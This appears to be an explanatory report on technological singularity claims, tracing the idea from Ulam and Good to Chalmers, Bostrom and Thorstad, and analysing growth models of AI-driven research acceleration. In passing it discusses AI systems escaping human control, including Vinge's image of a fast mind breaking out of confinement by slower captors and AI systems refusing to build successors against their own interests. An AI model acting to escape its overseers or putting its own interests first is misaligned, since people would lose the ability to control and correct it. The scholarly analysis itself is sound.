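# Singularity claims: whether self-improving technology makes change accelerate beyond control

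## What a singularity claim says

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology that speeds up its own improvement changes the world too fast for people to predict or control. The singularity claim is that such a period will come. The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means, roughly, a point at which a formula stops giving a finite value, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Writers about the future adopted it in the second half of the twentieth century. Most of them now have artificial intelligence in mind, because designing AI systems is work that an AI system might learn to do.

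The question became pressing in 2026, when AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their own development work AI systems do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

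Accounts of the singularity usually start with one sentence in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's summary of the conversation, not a quotation, and it leaves unclear which of them put it that way. It gives no date or mechanism. In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to every value instead of simply climbing to infinity. If the two mathematicians meant the phrase strictly, which they may not have, they were talking more about a breakdown of prediction than about unlimited growth.

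The mechanism came from the statistician I. J. Good, who did not use the word "singularity". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966), which most later writers date to 1965, he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought this was more likely than not to begin in the twentieth century, but it did not. He also thought that human survival depended on building the machine early, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

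The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge linked the word "singularity" to self-improving intelligence. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper first given at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human brain. In each case, the new minds would create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales, a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Vinge recognized that he was using the word differently from von Neumann, who seemed to him to have meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it there would be only a glut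 of technical riches.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea and changed it again. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period in which technical change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He dated it to around 2045, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed*. In his account, people merge with their technology and think faster along with it. Kurzweil also credited von Neumann with the insight that progress is exponential, though Ulam's sentence is not enough to support that.

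### Four claims that travel together

Writers have used the word "singularity" in a remark about technology in general, a forecast of superhuman minds and a forecast of humans merging with machines. These uses rest on four separate claims: that technical progress feeds on itself, that this feedback makes growth accelerate, that the acceleration becomes extreme, and that people cannot manage the result. Writers often treat these claims as if accepting one meant accepting all four.

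*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop as a system whose outputs today become inputs tomorrow, and notes that most technologies arguably have one. Engineers design computer chips on computers, for example, so better chips help to make better chips. Yet chip capacity kept doubling about every two years for decades, rather than doubling faster and faster. Each improvement supplied better tools but left harder problems, and, as the philosopher David Thorstad stresses in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the industry kept up even that pace only by using more labour and money.

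Growth can also accelerate without becoming extreme. If an economy's growth rate rose from 2 per cent a year to 3 per cent over a century, its growth would have accelerated, but people living through that century would not call it a rupture. The acceleration may also be steep but short. In a research note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill list several reasons faster AI progress might not last, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

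How much acceleration counts as extreme is partly a matter of choice, and writers have set very different thresholds. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the definitions used since Good. The economist William Nordhaus speaks of a singularity once the economy grows by more than 20 per cent a year, which doubles output in just under four years. Robin Hanson, also an economist, described a world economy that doubles in between a week and a month, compared with about fifteen years now. Evidence that made Nordhaus's threshold look likely could leave Hanson's scenario almost as improbable as before.

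Loss of control does not follow from speed alone. Kurzweil expected change as extreme as anyone has forecast, and he expected it to give people "power over our fates", though he acknowledged that it would also increase their capacity for destruction. Vinge's paper reports that Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, agreed that superhuman machines were coming soon but thought people could confine them, examine their results and use those results safely. Vinge replied that if you were locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than you, you would surely find a way out within some years of your own time. A growth curve cannot settle their disagreement about whether slower minds can confine a faster one.

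Predicting something is also different from controlling it. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot stop it, and the head of a laboratory can stop an experiment without knowing what it will show. An author who argues that the future has become unpredictable therefore needs a separate argument that it has become uncontrollable.

Technological change can also get out of control without an intelligence explosion. Von Neumann argued roughly this in *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 essay in Fortune. He wrote that technology had always had new territory to expand into, and that this had worked as a safety factor. By the middle of the century that room had run out, and technical progress was taking place in a world both "undersized and underorganized". He thought this had already led to a crisis, which did not depend on machines designing machines.

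A measured speed-up in AI research directly supports the claim about feedback. It bears on the loss of human control only under several further assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence.

### What counts as acceleration

"Accelerate" can mean that the amount added each year keeps rising, or that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. A savings account that pays 5 per cent a year accelerates only in the first sense, because it adds more money each year at a constant percentage rate. Economists who model growth usually look at the percentage rate, so they treat exponential growth as steady. An exponential curve has no point at which it turns explosive. The bend that Kurzweil calls the "knee of the curve" moves when the vertical axis is stretched. Growth that accelerates in the second, stricter sense is called super-exponential, and its best-known form is hyperbolic growth.

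| Growth | What the quantity does | Example, starting from 1 | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds the same amount each year | 1 + t | 11 after ten years |
| Exponential | multiplies by the same factor each year | doubles every year | 1,024 after ten years |
| Super-exponential | grows at a percentage rate that keeps rising | doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, three times in the third | about 36 quadrillion after ten years |
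| Hyperbolic | grows at a percentage rate proportional to its own size | A = 1/(1 − t) | 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99, no finite value at t = 1 |

The exponential and the hyperbola can be compared over the same ten years, with t = 1 at the end of the decade. After five years, the quantity that doubles annually has reached 32 and the hyperbola 2. After nine years, they have reached 512 and 10. The hyperbola stays below the exponential until about four days before the end, then passes every finite number. The size of a quantity is therefore a poor guide to which kind of growth is under way, and its doubling times are a better one. The exponential takes a year for each doubling, whereas the hyperbola takes five years for its first doubling and then half as long for each doubling as for the one before.

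Super-exponential growth need not reach infinity in a finite time. In the table's third example, the growth rate rises forever, but the quantity is finite on every date. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones introduced terms for this distinction. In a "Type I" growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any given time; in a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date. Many models of AI progress don't distinguish the two, because they use an equation in which any growth faster than exponential is hyperbolic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of self-improving AI, separates them. If each cycle of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of cycles fits into any finite period, so capability can grow super-exponentially without reaching a mathematical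 singularity.

### What a model's infinity means

The same essay retells an illustration that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985. In it, computing speed doubles every two years while human researchers do the work. Programs running on those computers then take over. Their first doubling still takes two years, but after it they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then half a year, then a quarter. These intervals add up to four years, when computing speed in the model becomes infinite.

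No real computer will have infinite speed, and the essay's author doubts that anyone in the field expects one to. Before the fourth year, some factor that the model leaves out must limit growth. New chips, for example, need factories, which take time to build and equip. The formula in the table also fails at t = 2, where it gives minus one, an impossible value for a quantity such as computing speed or economic output. Physicists similarly treat infinities in their equations as signs that a model has left the range in which it holds.

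A hyperbolic model can still be useful even though the infinite value it ends in is absurd. Exponential growth also fails eventually as a description of bacteria in a dish, but it describes the early hours very well. A hyperbola might fit AI progress for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability. But the equation can't be used to predict the level at which it will stop fitting, because a process that levels off at three times its starting point can look for a while like one that levels off at a million times. Kurzweil never relied on the infinity. He wrote that growth rates would stay finite, though so extreme that the change would look like a tear in history to people who had not enhanced themselves.

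### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

The modern debate uses the term "singularity" less than "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, popularised in the 2000s. Everyone who uses the phrase means that AI systems' abilities in some way feed back into making better AI systems. Beyond that, Cunningham and Whitfill found three usages. Some people, among them Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply it to any such feedback. Others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential. A third group uses it to mean full autonomy. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's report, apply it to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, which they say has not happened yet.

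The same people use the term in more than one of these senses. The month that report came out, Clark's own newsletter distinguished a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one in which AI laboratories merely see their productivity compound. A few weeks earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had used the phrase for AI that helps to speed up AI research, of which Anthropic reported early signs. The same article carried Clark's estimate of a better than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. A reader could conclude both that recursive self-improvement had begun and that it was probably two years off. Both can be true, because the first refers to AI helping with research and the second to AI training its own successor. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024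 to 2026 and complained that the same vocabulary covers everything from a system that revises its own answers to one that conducts AI research.

Neither full autonomy nor acceleration implies the other, though the two are easy to confuse. An AI system that replaced a laboratory's researchers one for one, at the same cost and speed, would build its successor without human help, but progress would continue at the old pace. Favaro and Clark describe a future in which people still choose the research directions and judge the results, AI does nearly all the rest, and the gains compound anyway. Progress would accelerate in that future without what they call recursive self-improvement.

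This report uses "recursive self-improvement" in its widest sense, to mean AI contributing to the making of better AI, whatever share of the work people still do. By that standard it is already happening, but we can conclude little from that about where it leads. Cunningham and colleagues use *self-sustaining acceleration* for a stronger idea, that the growth rate keeps rising even though outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, stay fixed. The condition matters because AI companies have been buying more chips every year, and progress that speeds up only because of increased spending is not self-sustaining. An *intelligence explosion* is a sharp, AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use the term more strictly, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, so an argument against an intelligence explosion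 in their sense may not rule out one in the looser sense.

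## The argument from self-improvement and its philosophical critics

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is three sentences long, and much of the later philosophical debate concerns a premise he left out. He had sketched the argument in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), writing that once people have a machine that is good enough, they can have it design a better one, and an explosion "will clearly occur". The version he published in 1965 replaces the "good enough" machine with one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including machine design. If people build such a machine, it can design better machines than they can, and since it is itself a machine that people designed, it can design one better than itself.

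The argument is coherent up to this point, but Good then assumes that the better machine can design a better one in turn, and so can each of its successors. This requires that a machine more intelligent than its designer also be a better designer. Even if that is true, an explosion might not follow, because the argument doesn't specify how much better each machine will be. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. If every gain is 10 per cent instead, the forty-ninth successor is more than a hundred times as capable as the first machine. Good therefore needed a further premise, that a better designer makes a proportionately better successor.

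In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), the philosopher David Chalmers reports a parody of Good's argument by a teacher in a Berkeley audience. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suspected the gains would not carry over proportionally. A teacher who is 10 per cent better need not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the limits of the human brain would probably make the gains shrink. He thought a defender of Good's argument could say that designing AI is different. But the two arguments have the same form, so the difference has to come from facts about AI design.

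### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the argument in steps, so anyone who rejects it has to say which step fails. He distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI will lead to AI+ soon after, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that. Each holds only "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

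For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine people will eventually be able to emulate, and that people should be able to achieve with foresight what evolution achieved without it. The second premise depends on how people first make AI, because not every method can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Better sex does not produce more intelligent children, and past a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately does not make the emulation more intelligent. Computer programs and learning algorithms, however, can nearly always be improved.

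The third premise introduces Good's explosion. Chalmers imagines a chain of AI systems in which each designs the next, and each is more intelligent than its designer by at least some fixed margin. Such a chain eventually reaches superintelligence. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains converges on a limit. Chalmers answered that his fixed margin rules out shrinking gains by definition. That is true, but he still has to show that such a chain will exist. For this he relies on his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This is the premise missing from Good's argument, and Chalmers calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

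The thesis needs to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. On its own, though, it gives only exponential growth, because gains of 10 per cent a generation, with generations of equal length, amount to a constant percentage rate. Chalmers gets to infinity in finite time only by adding a "speed explosion", Solomonoff's scenario in which each generation of machines also thinks twice as fast as the last. Chalmers sees the speed explosion partly as a fallback in case better designs run out. He wrote in 2012 that speed and numbers alone might then produce a system that does in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years.

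The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk. In a piece for IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, he complained that Chalmers would not define his three levels and used "absent defeaters" to excuse anything that might get in the way. Chalmers answers much of this complaint in his published paper, where he gives the definitions above and restricts defeaters to things that stop intelligent systems from using a capacity they already have to create other intelligent systems. These could include a war, a shortage of energy or money, a decision by people not to build such systems, a ban, or reluctance among the AI systems themselves, which might judge that successors were against their interests.

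Other obstacles would mean that the argument itself is wrong. Human intelligence might be close to the upper limit, people might be unable to design anything smarter than themselves, or the gains might shrink from one generation to the next. Even if one ability grew explosively, few others might grow with it.

Chalmers thinks that if anything prevents a singularity, it will most likely be a choice by people or machines not to go ahead. When he raised this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because it would fear a foreign power getting there first. They may be right, but that is a judgement about politics. Chalmers's argument, if sound, establishes what intelligent systems would be able to do, but not whether people could stop them.

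### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, does not need improvement to be always proportional. The model in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as Thorstad sets it out, has two quantities that can each vary:

Rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If optimisation power is 10 and recalcitrance is 5, intelligence rises by 2 units a year. If optimisation power doubles and recalcitrance halves, it rises by 8 units a year.

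Once a system helps to design its own improvements, the effort grows along with its intelligence. How fast its intelligence then grows depends on recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom starts with a system whose intelligence doubles every 18 months under constant human effort, and assumes that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. The system then adds its own effort, which equals the human effort at first and rises in proportion to its intelligence. Under these assumptions, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows about a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months. Other assumptions about recalcitrance give very different results.

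| Recalcitrance | First doubling | Thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence (Bostrom's assumption) | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | about 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | about 15 months | about 2,150 years |

All three paths start out fast, so someone who saw a system double its intelligence in about a year could not easily tell whether a further increase of a few hundredfold would take months or millennia.

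### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad divides the singularity hypothesis into three claims. The first is that artificial agents will become able to increase their own general intelligence. The second is that this intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. The third is that the result will be a discontinuity in human history, after which humanity's fate will depend largely on its dealings with these agents. For the sake of argument, Thorstad grants that "general intelligence" makes sense and that machines may come near the human level. He challenges the claim about growth, arguing that people who predict an intelligence explosion need to give strong reasons for it, though he does not claim to show that one is physically impossible.

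Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. He argues that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low prior probability (unlikely before anyone looks at the specific evidence), require extraordinary evidence. His 2022 working paper called the growth assumptions "implausible" and said that "very low credence" was appropriate. The version published in 2024 has "undersupported" and "low credence", which is easier to defend.

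How low the prior should be depends on what one compares AI with. A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of the paper, pointed to analyses in which the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run. More acceleration would not be extraordinary given that pattern, but it would be if one starts instead from the many processes that grew fast and then levelled off. The subject may still deserve attention even if one's credence is low. Chalmers thought that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

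Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it lies in the problem, not the researcher. He is probably right, but growth can still accelerate if the amount of research AI systems do grows faster than the amount each improvement requires. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, but also doubles the amount of research AI systems do in a month. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the last. If each doubling took three times as much research as the last, it would take 1.5 times as long. Thorstad himself notes that falling research productivity concerns what a fixed amount of research yields, not how much research AI systems could supply.

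His third reason is bottlenecks. If a process has ten steps of equal length and nine become instantaneous, the whole process runs only ten times faster. In AI, the slow steps might include mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. The best reply is that AI itself may ease the bottlenecks. Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods and new ways of exploiting energy. If they halved the time the tenth step takes, the process could run twenty times faster than at first. This is a reasonable hope, but he has no evidence that any particular step would speed up. Still, even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year, which is an intelligence explosion in the looser sense. To rule that out, a critic has to show that a bottleneck is tight enough to prevent such a speed-up, not just that one exists.

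Thorstad also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much energy goes through them, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that there are limits, and notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource such as energy. But he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest possible intelligence. If the limit on intelligence is far above the human level, growth could produce superintelligence before it stopped. We can infer little about how high that limit is from the limits on shrinking transistors.

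The last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but that few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

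But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings rise by the same 400 points for every tenfold increase in a player's odds of winning, so a steady climb in rating is an exponential climb in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to suggest a better measure. The commenter who raised long-run growth suggested the cost of doing as much research as a person does in a year. If that cost fell a thousandfold, the same budget would buy a thousand times as much research, even if nobody would call the machines a thousand times more intelligent.

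Another commenter asked why the growth has to be "sustained", since a few days of explosion might be enough. Someone in the same thread answered that a short burst would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a discontinuity. The first commenter replied that the break comes when humans are no longer the smartest agents and no longer control their own fate, regardless of how growth continues. They disagree partly about what counts as a discontinuity. If slightly superhuman machines are enough for one, the explosion can be brief, and much of Thorstad's case is weaker. But then someone has to explain how machines with only a slight advantage would take control. Thorstad says that the more slowly superintelligence emerges, the more time rivals have to compete for power and people have to react.

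### The evidence for proportional improvement

Thorstad also objects that Chalmers and Bostrom partly restate what they need to prove. Chalmers argues against shrinking gains by saying that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence is likely to bring breakthroughs that make the next generation more than 10 per cent better. He adds that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

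As Thorstad points out, the first of these restates the proportionality thesis. The second is a single observation from the early days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. It also conflates intelligence with the ability to design things, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. This criticism seems right to the extent that the Turing example cannot support a thesis about many generations of machines. Chalmers did not claim to have a proof. In 2012, he wrote that the success of his arguments might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and expressed "mild disappointment" that none of his commentators had focused on it.

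Bostrom gives five reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. The first three are that engineers might quickly tune up the first emulation of a brain, give an AI system far more to read, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to think the gains would last. The other two are that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, and that a system with good enough general reasoning might apply that reasoning to its own design. In Thorstad's view, these two merely express the hope behind the singularity hypothesis.

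Bostrom appeals to history for an example of falling recalcitrance. If capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, then the effort needed for each extra unit must have fallen in inverse proportion to capacity. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. The research needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so he concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

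This conclusion does not follow from the chip figures alone. The eighteenfold rise is in effort *per doubling* of capacity, whereas Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort *per unit* of capacity. If capacity doubled every two years over that period, it grew about three-millionfold, so the effort per unit fell more than a hundred-thousandfold. Bostrom assumed a faster fall, but his equation still gives hyperbolic growth if design effort rises in proportion to capacity. Thorstad's objection therefore depends on his claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware, which we cannot assess without defining intelligence.

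### Is there one thing that explodes?

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Bostrom for using three different conceptions of intelligence: the ability to do most cognitive tasks that humans do, a single measurable quantity of general mental effectiveness, and skill at prediction and planning. If these can vary independently, evidence that one is growing may give us little reason to think the others are.

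Chalmers has a version of his argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can write systems that program better still. That ability must also correlate with others that people care about. Chalmers thinks this is more plausible for doing science than for being happy, though a system that is good at design might be good at creating happy systems without being happy itself. An explosion in programming ability would not automatically bring wisdom or skill at waging war. Researchers can test which abilities rise together in machines.

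Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. A "proportionate" improvement therefore means nothing until someone has chosen a scale, and no experiment can show that one scale is the true one. It makes more sense to choose a measure because it is connected to something that matters in practice, such as the amount of research a system can do.

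After that choice, the remaining questions are mostly factual. Do systems that are better at research build proportionally better successors, and for how many generations? Does the supply of AI research grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement? Which steps stay slow? Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast Good's argument in much this way, as a question about how much growth comes from reinvesting cognitive work in better cognition, and called it an open problem.

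## When feedback produces acceleration in growth models

Economists had an equation for this kind of reinvestment long before anyone applied it to AI. Charles Jones published it in 1995, and it can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century although the number of researchers kept rising. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives it in this form:

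dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them chase the same idea or wait for each other. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

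Growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0.5, every doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve by 29 per cent. Technology can then grow at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps rising. Jones suggested that technology had made this rise possible by supporting a larger population. Michael Kremer's model of population growth relies on the same feedback.

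### Putting AI in the researchers' place

Suppose that AI systems can do every part of AI research as well as people. Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given quantity of computing power can do. The research workforce is then the computing power C multiplied by A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With L = C × A and C held constant, the equation becomes:

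Growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and growth is hyperbolic. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The table shows one case of each, with a first doubling that takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | takes about 7% less time | takes about 7% more time |
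| First ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 3.7 years | 7 years |
| Next ten doublings | 1.9 years | 14 years |
| All doublings together | about 15 times the first, or 7.5 years | no finite total |

The columns differ only in how much researchers hinder each other. One reaches infinity after seven and a half years, while growth in the other slows forever. Over the first thousandfold gain, however, they differ by less than a factor of two.

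The equation describes what happens after AI has taken over the research. The takeover itself could bring a large one-off jump in the pace of progress, because the chips used to train a leading model can afterwards run a great many copies of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that they could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies for models of that time. It suggests, as a rough estimate, that software efficiency might then double every one or two months instead of about every six.

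A process that slows down from such a start can still produce a lot of growth. In one of the report's examples, the first doubling of software capacity takes a month and each later one takes 35 per cent longer than the last, yet capacity still grows about thirtyfold in under a year. Someone who thinks λ is below β therefore has reason to expect an eventual slowdown, but that doesn't rule out rapid growth in the first year.

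### Evidence on duplicated effort and harder ideas

Researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β before AI takes over research. When technology grows steadily under human effort, λ ÷ β equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the research effort. This ratio, which economists call the return to research, is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. If it is above 1, λ is larger than β.

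*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues, contains the best-known measurements of research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues summarise it as showing that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research. Thorstad's argument against Bostrom uses the paper's finding that the research needed to double chip capacity has risen eighteenfold. These findings are good evidence that β is above zero.

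AI-led growth can still accelerate if β is smaller than λ, which means a return to research above 1. An eighteenfold rise in research is just over four doublings. If chip capacity doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, it doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of research, a return of about 5. Forethought reports similar returns, about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, but warns that they may be somewhat too high. The return was therefore far above 1 even though ideas for better chips became much harder to find. However, these figures count all spending on hardware research, and AI could replace only the thinking.

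The returns for software are lower and less certain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed the methods for estimating Jones's equation and concluded that practical difficulties can make the results "highly uncertain or unreliable". All three worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Forethought's report collects Epoch's central estimates for five fields:

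| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Four of the five are above 1, but the range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even the field Forethought considers most relevant could fall on either side of 1. The analysis also measures research effort by the number of researchers, although their average quality may have changed.

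Forethought first raises these numbers to between 1 and 4, because they omit new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training. It then lowers them to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power was also growing during the years the data cover. If larger experiments produced some of the progress, an estimate that counts only researchers overstates their contribution. Both adjustments are reasonable guesses, and either is large enough to determine whether the model predicts acceleration. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and gives about even odds that a loop in software alone would accelerate. The returns in the table above, 1.2 in the accelerating column and 0.8 in the slowing one, are both well inside that range.

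### When some tasks hold back the rest

So far, the model treats research as a single kind of work that more workers can always speed up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Its own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Efficiency gains add to the workforce but don't help with tasks AI cannot yet do.

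Ord also notes that the standard model describes a growing workforce instead of growing intelligence, but he therefore treats its forecast as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. The two views are compatible. If AI already matches the best researchers at every task, extra intelligence can only add to what extra copies achieve. If it falls short at some tasks, extra copies may not make up for the shortfall, in which case the model is too optimistic.

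The usual model of such gaps comes from a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which output depends on many tasks that cannot fully replace one another. Its key quantity, the elasticity of substitution σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, as wheels and frames do in bicycles. When σ is 1 or above, enough of one input can make up for almost any shortage of the other.

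Suppose AI takes over nine-tenths of research tasks and does each of them *a* times as productively as before, while the remaining tenth stays as it was. With ρ = 1 − 1/σ, the standard formula for overall research output is:

Speed-up = (0.9 × a^ρ + 0.1)^(1/ρ)

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times as productive | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
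| 0.25 | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 0.8 | about 220 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 | about 500 times | no limit |
| 2 | about 820 times | no limit |

Thorstad's bottleneck argument, in which making nine of ten steps instantaneous makes a process ten times faster, corresponds to the row for σ = 0.5. Small changes in σ around that value make a very large difference. The ceiling also rises if researchers move from tasks AI has taken over to the remaining ones, or if AI learns to do some of those too. Benjamin Jones (2025) names three quantities that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of tasks it does, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Benchmarks of AI ability mainly provide evidence about its productivity.

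### Can research labour replace computing power?

Computing power for experiments may be the scarce input in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. If experiments are essential, a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting for results.

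In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ between computing power and research labour at leading AI companies, using changes in their relative prices. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. In an alternative model, which allows for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, σ is close to zero, and extra labour achieves little without extra chips. The conclusion therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on wages and research computing are limited. Both later joined Cunningham's group, which called the findings inconclusive in its paper.

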